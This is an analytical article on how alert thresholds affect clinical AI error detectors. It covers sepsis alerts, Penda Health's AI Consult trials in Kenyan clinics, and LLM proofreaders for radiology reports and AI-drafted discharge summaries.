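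Alert tiering ranks alerts by severity and lets only the most serious interrupt, as AI Consult does with its red and yellow responses. In effect, it uses two thresholds, a high one for alerts that interrupt and a lower one for alerts that are only displayed. Users will probably miss more of the alerts that don't interrupt, so tiering corrects more errors only if users' response to the interrupting ones improves enough to compensate. There is little evidence that it does. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes tiering, requiring explanations for overriding severe alerts, and automatic suppression as feasible in single-site studies.

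Changing when alerts appear may be easier than any of these. Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' data appeared when a clinician opened the patient's chart. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue* complained about alerts at that moment because they had opened the chart to do something else.

Silencing repeat sepsis alerts may cause harm. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that muted alerts on a patient for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but positive predictive value remained low. They recommend such strategies as one way to manage the alert burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. In their explanation, patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then silences the software as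 the real onset approaches. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore allow a new one if the patient's score rises sharply. It should also test the complete rule, because the underlying model's error rates no longer match those of the alerts staff see.

### How far this applies to completed work

A sepsis alert is a forecast, so nobody can check whether it is right when it appears, and even afterwards the answer depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested one set of scores against three accepted definitions and obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can make the case more likely to count as sepsis. An error detector for completed work usually flags something a reader can check immediately, such as a citation to a case that may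 not exist. If the check takes a minute, a sceptical reader may still do it, which makes a low positive predictive value easier to tolerate than on a ward.

A sepsis model also scores each patient repeatedly, while a finished document may need only one check. At Michigan, the median patient received 93 sepsis scores, each of which could have triggered a false alert. Muting a dismissed flag is safer in document review, as long as the document hasn't changed. Finished work can often wait, so reviewers can sort flags by score instead of being interrupted by them during another task. This should reduce overload more than it reduces distrust of the flags.

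Drug alerts are closer to AI error detectors than sepsis alerts are, since they check an order that a doctor has just written, but their record is no better. When errors are rare, most flags on finished work will also be false, and readers can learn to distrust them just as prescribers have. The rate at which this happens can't be carried over from the hospital studies. The 30% fall per reminder comes from busy primary care visits in New York, and a law office or a radiology department would have to measure its own.

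An older experiment, reported in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012), tested alerts on decisions that doctors had already made. Software trained on the records of heart surgery patients estimated how likely each drug order or laboratory test was, given the patient's condition, and flagged decisions that looked very unlikely and still did a day later. Fifteen critical care experts judged 222 of these alerts and considered between 25% and 66% of them useful, depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was. The lowest rate is no better than the best sepsis figures, but the highest came from the strongest outliers, which suggests that a strict threshold can keep flags on past decisions worth reading. However, the experts were reviewing old cases for a study, so their ratings don't measure how often a doctor on duty would have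 acted on the alerts.

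## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: a threshold set by the clinic's own staff

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi and owns AI Consult, the language-model checker that returns green, yellow and red responses. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and treats everything from coughs to chest pain. Penda's staff decided what deserves a red alert, and two large studies have since tested the tool on real patients. Errors are far more common in these clinics than in the earlier example of 10,000 documents. In the first study, physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, so a red alert there is much more likely to be right than a typical sepsis alert.

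Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. To use it, a clinician had to press a button and choose one of four prompts, as *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and in January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit in the background.

### From a finished field to a colour

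A check starts when the clinician fills in a key field of the electronic record and moves to another. The software then sends the record so far, without anything that identifies the patient, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Each of the five checks has its own instructions and receives everything the previous one did, plus the new entries.

| Check | What it adds | Example of a red response in the instructions |
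|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Age, sex, pregnancy, vital signs, main complaint | Headache, blurred vision and very high blood pressure in late pregnancy |
| Clinical notes | History and examination | High fever and severe headache in a child, with no check for meningitis |
| Investigations | Tests and their results | A stool test for severe chest pain |
| Diagnosis | The clinician's diagnosis | A simple bladder infection, despite fever and flank pain |
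| Treatment | Medicines and referrals | Only paracetamol for a severely dehydrated toddler |

The response arrives in under three seconds on average. Green shows a checkmark, and yellow rings a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they may then leave the record unchanged. If the clinician changes the entry, the check runs again and may return a different colour.

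Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert started a check of whatever the clinician was still writing, and the unfinished text could set off another red alert. These alerts came from checking too early, so a stricter severity rule would have been the wrong remedy. Clinicians also needed a visible green signal, because without one they kept waiting in case a warning was coming.

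### How wording sets the threshold

AI Consult has five sets of instructions, so it has in effect five thresholds for red and five for yellow. Korom and colleagues say red is meant for cases with a high probability or high severity of harm. The cost rule would multiply probability by severity, but the instructions contain no formula, so the model has to weigh the two by comparing each case with the written examples.

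Missing vital signs can trigger red because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Under the final instructions, a record with no vital signs is red, and one that lacks only some is usually yellow. In one worked example, the record of a four-year-old with a cough and difficulty breathing has no respiratory rate, and the correct answer given is red.

The early red alerts about missing history were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much fuller notes than a busy clinic writes. Penda therefore added a passage headed "Dialed-up threshold", which instructs the model not to return red over side issues such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat. In the passage's example, a woman has had abdominal pain for three days, her notes contain nothing about her periods, and the answer is yellow. Penda knew that some real omissions would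 now trigger only a bell that clinicians can ignore, instead of a window they have to view.

Unlike a numeric threshold, a written one can contradict itself. One line of the vital-signs instructions puts a breathing complaint without a recorded oxygen level or respiratory rate under yellow, and a later line puts it under red. The example of the coughing child probably makes the model more likely to choose red, but the only way to find out is to run such cases and count how many it marks red.

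Korom and colleagues report no such count for either the old or the new wording. Penda's quality and IT teams tested the tool themselves, then adjusted it during a month of live use based on surveys, group discussions and visits to every clinic. They stopped it from asking for history that Penda doesn't routinely collect and for tests its clinics don't offer. Clinicians chose to rate about one in eight responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were favourable. The unfavourable share fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% later.

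This kind of feedback is biased because a clinician notices a false red alert at once, but nobody notices an error that the tool has marked green. Complaints will therefore tend to push the threshold up, so a clinic that tunes its detector this way should also have someone check the cases marked green for errors.

### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

In shadow mode, AI Consult runs as usual and logs its responses, but the clinician doesn't see them. During the 2025 study, Penda used shadow mode for the clinicians who did not have the tool, which gave the study a comparison group that most alert research lacks.

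Penda's managers mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response to any check was red. It started at 35–40% among clinicians both with and without AI Consult, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound, and then focused on how clinicians responded to them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers discussed real cases at training sessions and told each clinician their rate and how it ranked among their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

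The share of visits whose first response to any check was red also fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% without it. Clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some problems before the tool could flag them. By the end, 35% of visits with the tool started red and 20% finished red, so clinicians cleared about four in ten of the red visits. Without the tool, they cleared between one and two in ten. The difference is a rough estimate of how much a visible alert adds, because a visit can also turn red at a later check.

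A clinician can clear a red alert without improving the patient's care, for example by adding a sentence to the notes. The rate also counts every justified override as a failure. One clinician complained of getting red responses for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. If managers rank staff by this number, a clinician who is right to ignore an alert has a reason to comply anyway. Penda could reduce the problem by having someone review a sample of overrides and removing the justified ones from the count.

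The improvement was also uneven, which the average of 20% does not show. The best tenth of clinicians went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, while the worst tenth got worse again towards the end. Coaching does not seem to have reached them.

### The 2025 study

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each clinic, which left 57 with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups total 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

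| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Investigations | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

These results cover only the period from March, when coaching was under way. In the first month, with the same tool but no coaching, diagnostic errors were 6% lower and treatment errors 4% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The tool was also being improved during that month, so coaching may not explain the whole difference between the two periods.

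The reductions are relative. The number of visits needed to avoid one error implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. At 14 visits for each treatment error avoided, the difference adds up to about 48 minutes of a clinician's time, though errors of other kinds also fell over the same visits.

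OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors work there, and most of the others work for Penda. Because the raters were blinded, these ties are unlikely to have influenced individual ratings. The researchers published their analysis code, but outsiders can't rerun it because the patient data are private. The raters are a bigger source of uncertainty, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI's models, given the same task, produced larger estimates of the benefit, such as a 22% reduction in treatment errors from GPT-4.1. Those estimates are weak evidence, since a model may give higher ratings to notes that a clinician wrote in response to a related model's feedback, a risk that Korom and colleagues acknowledge.

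Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About six in ten patients had no follow-up answer.

### The 2026 trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial designed to measure patient outcomes began in the same clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool fell outside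 its oversight, so the regulator had no say in Penda's severity rules.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

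Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio was about 1.08, which slightly favours care without the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the way patients were spread across the clinics offers a likely reason. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without. Pipeline contributed 90 with and 585 without. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to fail treatment whoever saw them, the AI Consult group would look worse in the raw totals. The following example uses the real numbers of patients at the two clinics with invented numbers of failures:

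| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 24 of 401 (6.0%) | 49 of 1,088 (4.5%) |
| Pipeline | 12 of 585 (2.1%) | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Both | 36 of 986 (3.7%) | 50 of 1,178 (4.2%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in the total. The trial's statistical model in effect compares patients within the same clinic, and also allows for differences between clinicians, so it can detect a benefit that is hidden in the totals. This may be what happened, but checking would require the failure rates at each clinic, which the paper does not list. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, which fits this explanation. But the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these estimates are weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be. The 2025 study avoided most of this problem by dividing the clinicians within each clinic into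 groups.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but its interval runs from a substantial benefit (13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients) to a slight harm (one more). The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* fits the experts' ratings of the clinicians' notes and plans but leaves out the main outcome, on which the trial found no significant difference.

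### One thousand red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a total of 91.8%. It rated the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases (4.2%). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The override rate of 23.2% is lower than is usual for drug alerts, but the panel calculated it by reading records, while most drug-alert studies rely on clicks. Full compliance was even less common, at 19.5%.

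The panel considered 284 of the clinicians' decisions justified and 716 (71.6%) unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 red alerts altogether, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. Many may have done the easy part of a recommendation, such as recording another measurement, without changing the prescription. Agweyu and colleagues do not say what the panel objected to, so this is a guess. If it is right, Penda would gain more from putting the most important action first in each alert than from changing the threshold.

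A suggestion can be appropriate even when the clinician's original plan was also acceptable, so the share of red alerts that pointed to a real error can be lower than the 91.8% of cases in which the advice was good. In the 2025 study, physicians who rated the visits without seeing any alert found an error in 46% of the diagnoses and 68% of the treatments whose last response was red. Those figures leave out alerts that clinicians had already acted on, which were probably better than average. The positive predictive value of a fresh red alert may therefore be higher, though it is still likely to be well below 92%.

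### What green let through

The trial's review covered red alerts only, so it can't show what the tool missed. The 2025 study did measure this, by comparing the physicians' ratings with the last colour of each check:

| Share with an error | Last response red | Last response yellow | Last response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
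| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The last column is the false omission rate, excluding errors that clinicians had already corrected. One in five diagnoses and one in three treatments that ended in green contained an error. Given how often the raters differed, another physician would probably have disagreed with some of these ratings. Even so, a clinician shouldn't take the checkmark as confirmation that the plan is right.

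For investigations, errors were about as common under green as under red, so the colours did not help identify them. Red responses were rare, which makes the estimate of their error rate imprecise, but a clinic copying the design would have no evidence for letting this check interrupt staff.

Sensitivity is harder to establish because it depends on the number of visits in each colour. Korom and colleagues do not report those numbers, but the widths of their confidence intervals give rough estimates. Of the diagnostic errors still in the records at the end of the visit, about 16% were in red visits, 55% in yellow and 28% in green. For treatment errors, the shares were about 24%, 64% and 12%. Most of the remaining errors had therefore received some warning, usually a yellow one, which the clinician was free to ignore.

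These shares understate how many errors the tool initially flagged, because they exclude errors that clinicians corrected after a red alert. The shadow-mode visits do not have this problem, since nobody saw the alerts. If Penda published the colours and the physicians' ratings for just those visits, anyone could calculate each threshold's sensitivity and see how many errors moved from red to yellow when the wording changed. The trial's researchers plan to release colours and expert ratings for some 2,000 visits within a year of publication, which should help.

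In patient safety reports from the 2025 study, AI Consult did not prompt a safer course when a clinician misdiagnosed a child's peptic ulcer, when another prescribed an unsuitable medicine in early pregnancy, or when a third overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. The reports also describe two patients who died after red alerts that did not change their care, and a more sensitive threshold would not have helped either of them. One, a young adult with chest pain, had seen a clinician without access to the tool, so the alerts were recorded only in the shadow-mode log. The other, an infant with low oxygen, had seen a clinician with access, but during the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

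### Why better notes did not bring a detectable gain in outcomes

In the trial, experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating than those without it for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. If the advice was mostly sound and the notes improved, one would expect patients to do better too.

Treatment failures may have fallen by an amount too small for the trial to detect. Its planners chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in 2025, detecting the change would take about 64,000 patients in each group, almost 14 times as many as the trial had. This estimate comes from a standard calculation that uses the trial's own allowance for patients sharing a clinician.

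Most errors in primary care also do little visible harm within two weeks. For example, an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the cold still clears up. If physicians find a treatment error in about 57% of visits and treatment fails in only 2%, then no more than about one error in 28 can lead to a failure, even if errors cause every failure. The 2025 study found 7.2 percentage points fewer treatment errors. At that rate, this reduction would prevent at most two or three failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the range the trial could not rule out.

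How the clinics used the tool may also have mattered. The trial added no incentives for clinicians to respond to alerts, because it was meant to test the tool in routine care. In 2025, the tool had no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment before the coaching began. Some clinicians in the trial's control group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and kept the habits they learned, which would make the two groups more alike.

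Better notes can also overstate the change in care, because clinicians can copy the tool's suggestions into the notes that the experts judge. Prescribing changed much less. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without, with no clear difference in how often the choice was correct. Spending on antibiotics fell slightly, by about 15 US cents per patient, compared with 4 cents for running the model.

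The trial counted return visits with unresolved symptoms as failures, which may hide some of AI Consult's benefit. A clinician who rightly withheld an antibiotic could end up with a worse result, because patients apparently expect medicine and look for it elsewhere if they don't get it. In the 2025 study, 8% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12% of those who received only appropriate ones.

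With the older, button-operated version, clinicians often changed nothing even when the advice was sound. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024. The advice fully or mostly addressed the problems in the notes in 97% of visits, but clinicians changed nothing in 62%. They took up 22% of the beneficial advice. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) some or all of it appeared in the final record.

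Part of the gap has a simpler explanation than clinicians preferring bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Such advice requires no change, so it ends up in the final record by default, whereas following good advice usually means reversing a decision while the patient is waiting.

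## Proofreading radiology reports and clinical notes when errors are rare

Errors are much rarer in finished radiology reports than in visits at the Nairobi clinics, so a larger share of the flags tends to be false. In each report, a radiologist describes the scan in a findings section and states the conclusion in an impression. Proofreading software reads only this text, not the scan, and looks for errors such as a fracture described as being on the left and, a few lines later, on the right.

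### From one prompt to three passes

In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to remove false flags while keeping the correct ones. They ran 1,000 reports from a public database of hospital records, 250 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, through three versions of a proofreader built on OpenAI's o3 model.

In the simplest version, a single prompt told o3 to read the whole report, look for errors and decide whether each one was real. The two-pass version first used a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, to extract the findings and the impression, leaving out headers, clinical history and notes on technique. o3 then did the same job on the shorter text. The three-pass version kept the extraction step but split o3's job between two prompts, one to list every possible error and another to re-examine each candidate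 in the context of the full report. Two physicians screened all the flags, and two radiologists made the final decision on each.

| Per 1,000 reports | One prompt | With extraction | With extraction and a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| False flags | 179 | 151 | 74 |
| Positive predictive value | 6.3% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Cost of running the models | $9.72 | $6.85 | $5.57 |
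| Radiologist's time, at one minute per flag | $905 | $777 | $417 |

The extra passes made the software cheaper to run because extraction left less text for the expensive model to read, and the separate check ran only when there was a candidate error. But the model costs very little compared with the radiologist's time, which Kim and colleagues price at $4.74 a minute. With both included, finding each real error cost about $76 with one prompt and $30 with three passes. The saving may be smaller in practice because the remaining flags are harder to judge and may each take longer than a minute.

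Extraction removed flags caused by the report's header, such as when the single prompt had flagged two legitimate dates of earlier scans as a contradiction. The separate check removed flags raised by comparing statements about different things. For example, one report described the great vessels as normal in its chest section and a large vein as compressed in its abdomen section, and both statements were true.

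Radiologists also sorted 30 false flags from each version by cause. Header text, mismatched sections and trivial spelling differences caused 7 of the 30 with one prompt and none with three passes. Kim and colleagues stress this change, but it can't explain most of the improvement, because 7 in 30 corresponds to about 42 of the 179 false flags and the total fell by 105. The rest of the drop must have come from the two causes that still dominate, harmless differences in wording and contradictions that aren't there. Scaled up from these small samples, false flags of those two kinds fell from about 137 to 72, so the check seems to reject many subtle false flags as well as the obvious ones.

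### Why a separate check can do what a threshold cannot

Raising a threshold removes correct flags along with false ones, because the detector's score is the only thing that separates them. A verifier adds a second judgment about each flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, the lenient detector raised 90 correct flags and 990 false ones. If a verifier keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, 81 correct flags and 99 false ones remain. The strict threshold also gave 99 false flags, but it caught only 70 errors.

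A verifier can't find errors that the detector missed. It helps sensitivity only indirectly, by making it practical to run the detector at a more lenient setting. In Kim and colleagues' data, the gain from 12 errors caught to 14 could easily be chance, but they did show that false flags fell by more than half with no visible drop in real errors caught.

Rewording a single prompt may not achieve this. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two GPT-4 prompts for the same task, in which one was more sensitive, the other was more specific, and the overall scores did not differ. The verifier also has to be good enough to identify the detector's mistakes. When Kim and colleagues ran the three-pass version with o4-mini instead of o3, its positive predictive value was 8.1%, about the same as o3's without a separate check.

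Extraction can even make results worse. On 300 chest X-ray reports that had already been cleaned up, it raised the number of false flags from 22 to 41, and the separate check then reduced it to 17.

In the study's cost analysis, 88 candidates went to the verifier and 88 flags came out. If both figures are right, the verifier rejected nothing, and the whole gain came from having the detector list errors without also judging them. The paper gives examples of rejected flags, so a reporting error is more likely, but a hospital that copies the design should log how many candidates its verifier rejects.

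Nobody read the reports that the software left unflagged, so its sensitivity is unknown. The 14 errors it found might be nearly all of those present or only half. With so few errors, the positive predictive value is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 9% to 25%. The sample excluded reports that physicians had already marked as wrong, which probably made errors rarer than usual. Reviewers counted suspected errors they could not confirm as false flags. They did the same with typing mistakes, so a department that wants those corrected would find more of the flags useful.

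### Error-rich test sets and ordinary reports

*Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a set of 828 correct and 828 faulty reports, all written by GPT-4. *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how different the results can be on ordinary reports. On a set of head CT reports, half of them with planted errors, GPT-4 caught 84% of interpretive errors, such as a missing finding, and 89% of factual errors, such as a wrong side. On 10,000 unaltered reports that physicians had considered error-free, it found 96 errors, but only 5% of its flags were right.

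That implies about 1,800 false flags, or 18% of the correct reports. If half the reports were faulty, 82% of the flags from a detector with the same false-positive rate and 86% sensitivity would be correct.

Several Chinese hospitals have since tested AI proofreaders on errors that their own radiologists made. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on planted errors and then on 800 emergency reports in Guangzhou. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei et al., 2026) mixed reports containing real errors, taken from a Wenzhou hospital's record of corrections, with an equal number of correct reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Qwen3 on three months of reports in Kunming. *RadCLARE*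 (Pan, Lou et al., 2025) evaluated a proofreader already in daily use in Wuhan.

| | Reports with an error | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4, planted errors | 50% | 84–89% | – |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4, ordinary reports | 1% found | unknown | 5% |
| Kim and colleagues, three passes, ordinary reports | 1.4% found | unknown | 16% |
| Shen and colleagues, planted errors | 50% | 84% | 92% |
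| Shen and colleagues, ordinary reports | 15% found | unknown | 57% |
| Zhou and colleagues, real errors, balanced set | 50% | 83% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary reports | 4.6% | 99% | 90% |
| Pan and colleagues, annotated sample | about 51% | 86% | 88% |

"Found" means that reviewers looked only at flagged reports, so the true share is higher.

In Shen and colleagues' study, lower prevalence explains nearly all of the drop in positive predictive value from 92% to 57%. DeepSeek-R1 raised five false flags in the planted set. If all five fell on the 50 correct reports, the false-positive rate was 10%. With that rate and the same sensitivity, the positive predictive value at a prevalence of 15% would be about 59%. Errors may have been so common in Guangzhou because the reports were drafts, though the paper describes them as unverified in its methods section and verified in its abstract.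 Omissions, such as a finding left out of the impression, were the most common error, accounting for 56 of the 117 found.

Zhou and colleagues do not report a positive predictive value, but they give DeepSeek-R1's false-positive rate as 3%. At an error prevalence of 1.4%, about 28% of its flags would be correct.

Kunming's higher error rate explains only part of its 90% positive predictive value. At Kunming's rate of 4.6%, with nothing else changed, the three-pass proofreader's positive predictive value would have risen from 16% to about 39%. The rest of the difference comes from Kunming's much lower false-positive rate, about 0.5% of correct reports compared with 7.5%. That rate is lower partly because Wang and colleagues counted typing and numbering mistakes as real errors.

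Their study is the only one of these to measure sensitivity on a full stream of ordinary reports. Two senior radiologists read all 95,582 reports without seeing the model's output. Qwen3's 99% accuracy on the full set is surprisingly high, given how often the radiologists disagreed. Their initial agreement on which reports contained errors was 0.79, while the model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.94 on the same scale. Qwen3's accuracy was also only 96% on the 10,000 reports used to select it, which is barely better than flagging nothing when 4.6% of reports contain errors. Another hospital should repeat the test on its own reports before relying on the 99% figure.

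In Wuhan, the software checks each report after the radiologist submits it and opens a pop-up window if it finds an error. The share of reports with an error fell from 4.19% in the year before the software was introduced to 0.85% in the 16 months after. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the department could have contributed. The 1.4 million reports were too many to read by hand, so the count probably relied on software and left out errors that software misses.

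The 88% precision is less convincing as an estimate for daily use. Pan and colleagues describe their 1,000 annotated reports as a random sample from the earlier year, but they found 506 errors, while a 4.19% error rate would give about 42 faulty reports. The software wrongly flagged 58 of the roughly 494 correct reports, or 12%. If it wrongly flagged the same share of correct reports across the department, with errors in 4.19% of all reports, only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

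Sensitivity can also change with the types of error in the test. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted one potentially harmful error in each of 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of them and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. Both did worst on physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 caught 34% to 48% of these, depending on the type of scan. In MRI reports, it also missed half of the errors that put a lesion in the wrong place, which could send a surgeon to the wrong side.

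Every report in that test contained an error, so the test can't measure false flags, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The models are no longer current, and the prompt included no examples. When Shen and colleagues added six sample reports to their prompt, DeepSeek-R1's detection rate rose from 61% to 84%. Even so, a department can't assume that a detector with 85% sensitivity for spelling and left–right mistakes will do as well on other errors.

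### Checking text that AI has written

When software writes a clinical note, a detector can compare each sentence with the source, which may be the patient's record or a transcript of the visit. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, do this for discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. CuraView links the patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and other records into a network, and retrieves the part that bears on each sentence. A language model then grades the evidence:

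| Grade | Relation to the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | States the same thing | A matching diagnosis code |
| E2 | Supports it indirectly | "Has diabetes", for a patient on long-term metformin with no recorded diagnosis |
| E3 | Contains no support | An appendectomy that appears nowhere |
| E4 | Contradicts it | Aspirin 325 mg, where the record has 81 mg |

The test covered 1,103 sentences about 50 patients. For E4 errors, recall was 90.9% and precision was 76.5%. For E3 and E4 errors together, recall was 83.5% and precision was 81.2%. Including weaker evidence would normally lower precision. Precision may have risen here because an invented fact graded as a contradiction counts as a mistake in the E4 figures but as a success in the combined figures.

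Errors were also common in these sentences because another language model had planted them, by default in 40% of the sentences. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found unsupported statements in only 1.47% of sentences in AI-written summaries. If 40% of the test sentences contained errors, CuraView's false-positive rate was about 13%. If only 1.47% contained errors, its precision would be about 9%. A 22-sentence summary, the average length in the test, would then get nearly three false flags, and only about one summary in four would get a correct flag.

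The kinds of error differed too. Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on 154 sentences written by Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and it flagged 45. It classed 38 of those as inventions, which usually means grade E3. No physician checked these flags, and a 13% false-positive rate would produce about 20 flags even if every sentence were correct. A missing record is also weak evidence of an invention. In one example, CuraView flagged a true statement about intravenous fluids because the recorded procedures didn't include them.

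CuraView is a research system, but Abridge already uses a similar detector in commercial software that drafts notes from recorded visits. In *New Innovations, Insights, Reports, and More for Healthcare Executives* (2025), Abridge said it had more than 150 health systems as partners. Its detector rates each claim on a five-level scale from direct support in the transcript to contradiction, and separately rates the severity of unsupported claims as major, moderate or minimal.

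Abridge says its software finds and fixes such claims before the clinician sees the draft, and is six times as likely to do so as standard models. Readers can't tell from this ratio how many errors remain or how many correct statements the software changes. When correction is automatic, a false flag takes none of the clinician's time, but it may remove a true statement from the note, and the clinician may not notice.

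### A threshold for each kind of error

A wrong drug dose can kill a patient, while a clumsy phrase usually does no harm, so the two don't need the same threshold for flagging. A hospital can use evidence grades to set separate thresholds without asking the model for a percentage. It checks a sample of sentences at each grade and counts how many are wrong.

Suppose 50% of E4 sentences, 8% of E3 sentences and 1% of E2 sentences are wrong. If the hospital would accept 49 false flags to catch one more wrong dose, the cost rule puts the threshold for doses at 2%, and the software should flag both E3 and E4. If the hospital would accept only four false flags to catch one more wording fault, the threshold for wording is 20%, and the software should flag only E4. The error rates may differ between doses and wording, so the hospital should sample them separately.

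Ye and colleagues suggest showing E4 flags for immediate review and putting E3 flags in a queue. They also recommend favouring recall for drug doses and giving precision more weight in routine document review. These suggestions can conflict, because a drug that the software added with no basis in the record would get an E3 and wait in the queue with harmless additions. Sorting flags by content as well as grade avoids this, because an unsupported drug can then go straight to the clinician.

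Wang and colleagues propose automatic alerts for factual errors and prompts for a radiologist to review interpretive ones. This fits their results, since precision was near 100% for unit and numbering mistakes but 75% when the impression contradicted the findings. However, the scheme ranks errors by how reliably the software detects them rather than by severity. A misnumbered line would trigger an alert, while a report that describes a fracture and then concludes there is none would only prompt a review. Abridge's separate ratings for evidence and severity are better suited to deciding how to flag an error.

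The software also has to identify which sentences concern a dose, and CuraView often misclassified the type of error. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.59 for medication errors and 0.15 for reversed negatives, such as "no diabetes" becoming "diabetes". It would be safer to apply the lower threshold to every sentence that mentions a drug, whatever error type the model assigns.

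Sensitivity also needs checking by error severity. In the balanced set that Zhou and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1 detected 83% of errors overall, including 91% of minor errors and 80% of clinically significant ones, though their larger test set showed no notable difference by severity.

A verification step can follow the same rule by prompting the model to discard any flag on wording that might be acceptable, but keep every flag on a drug dose unless the record clearly confirms the dose.

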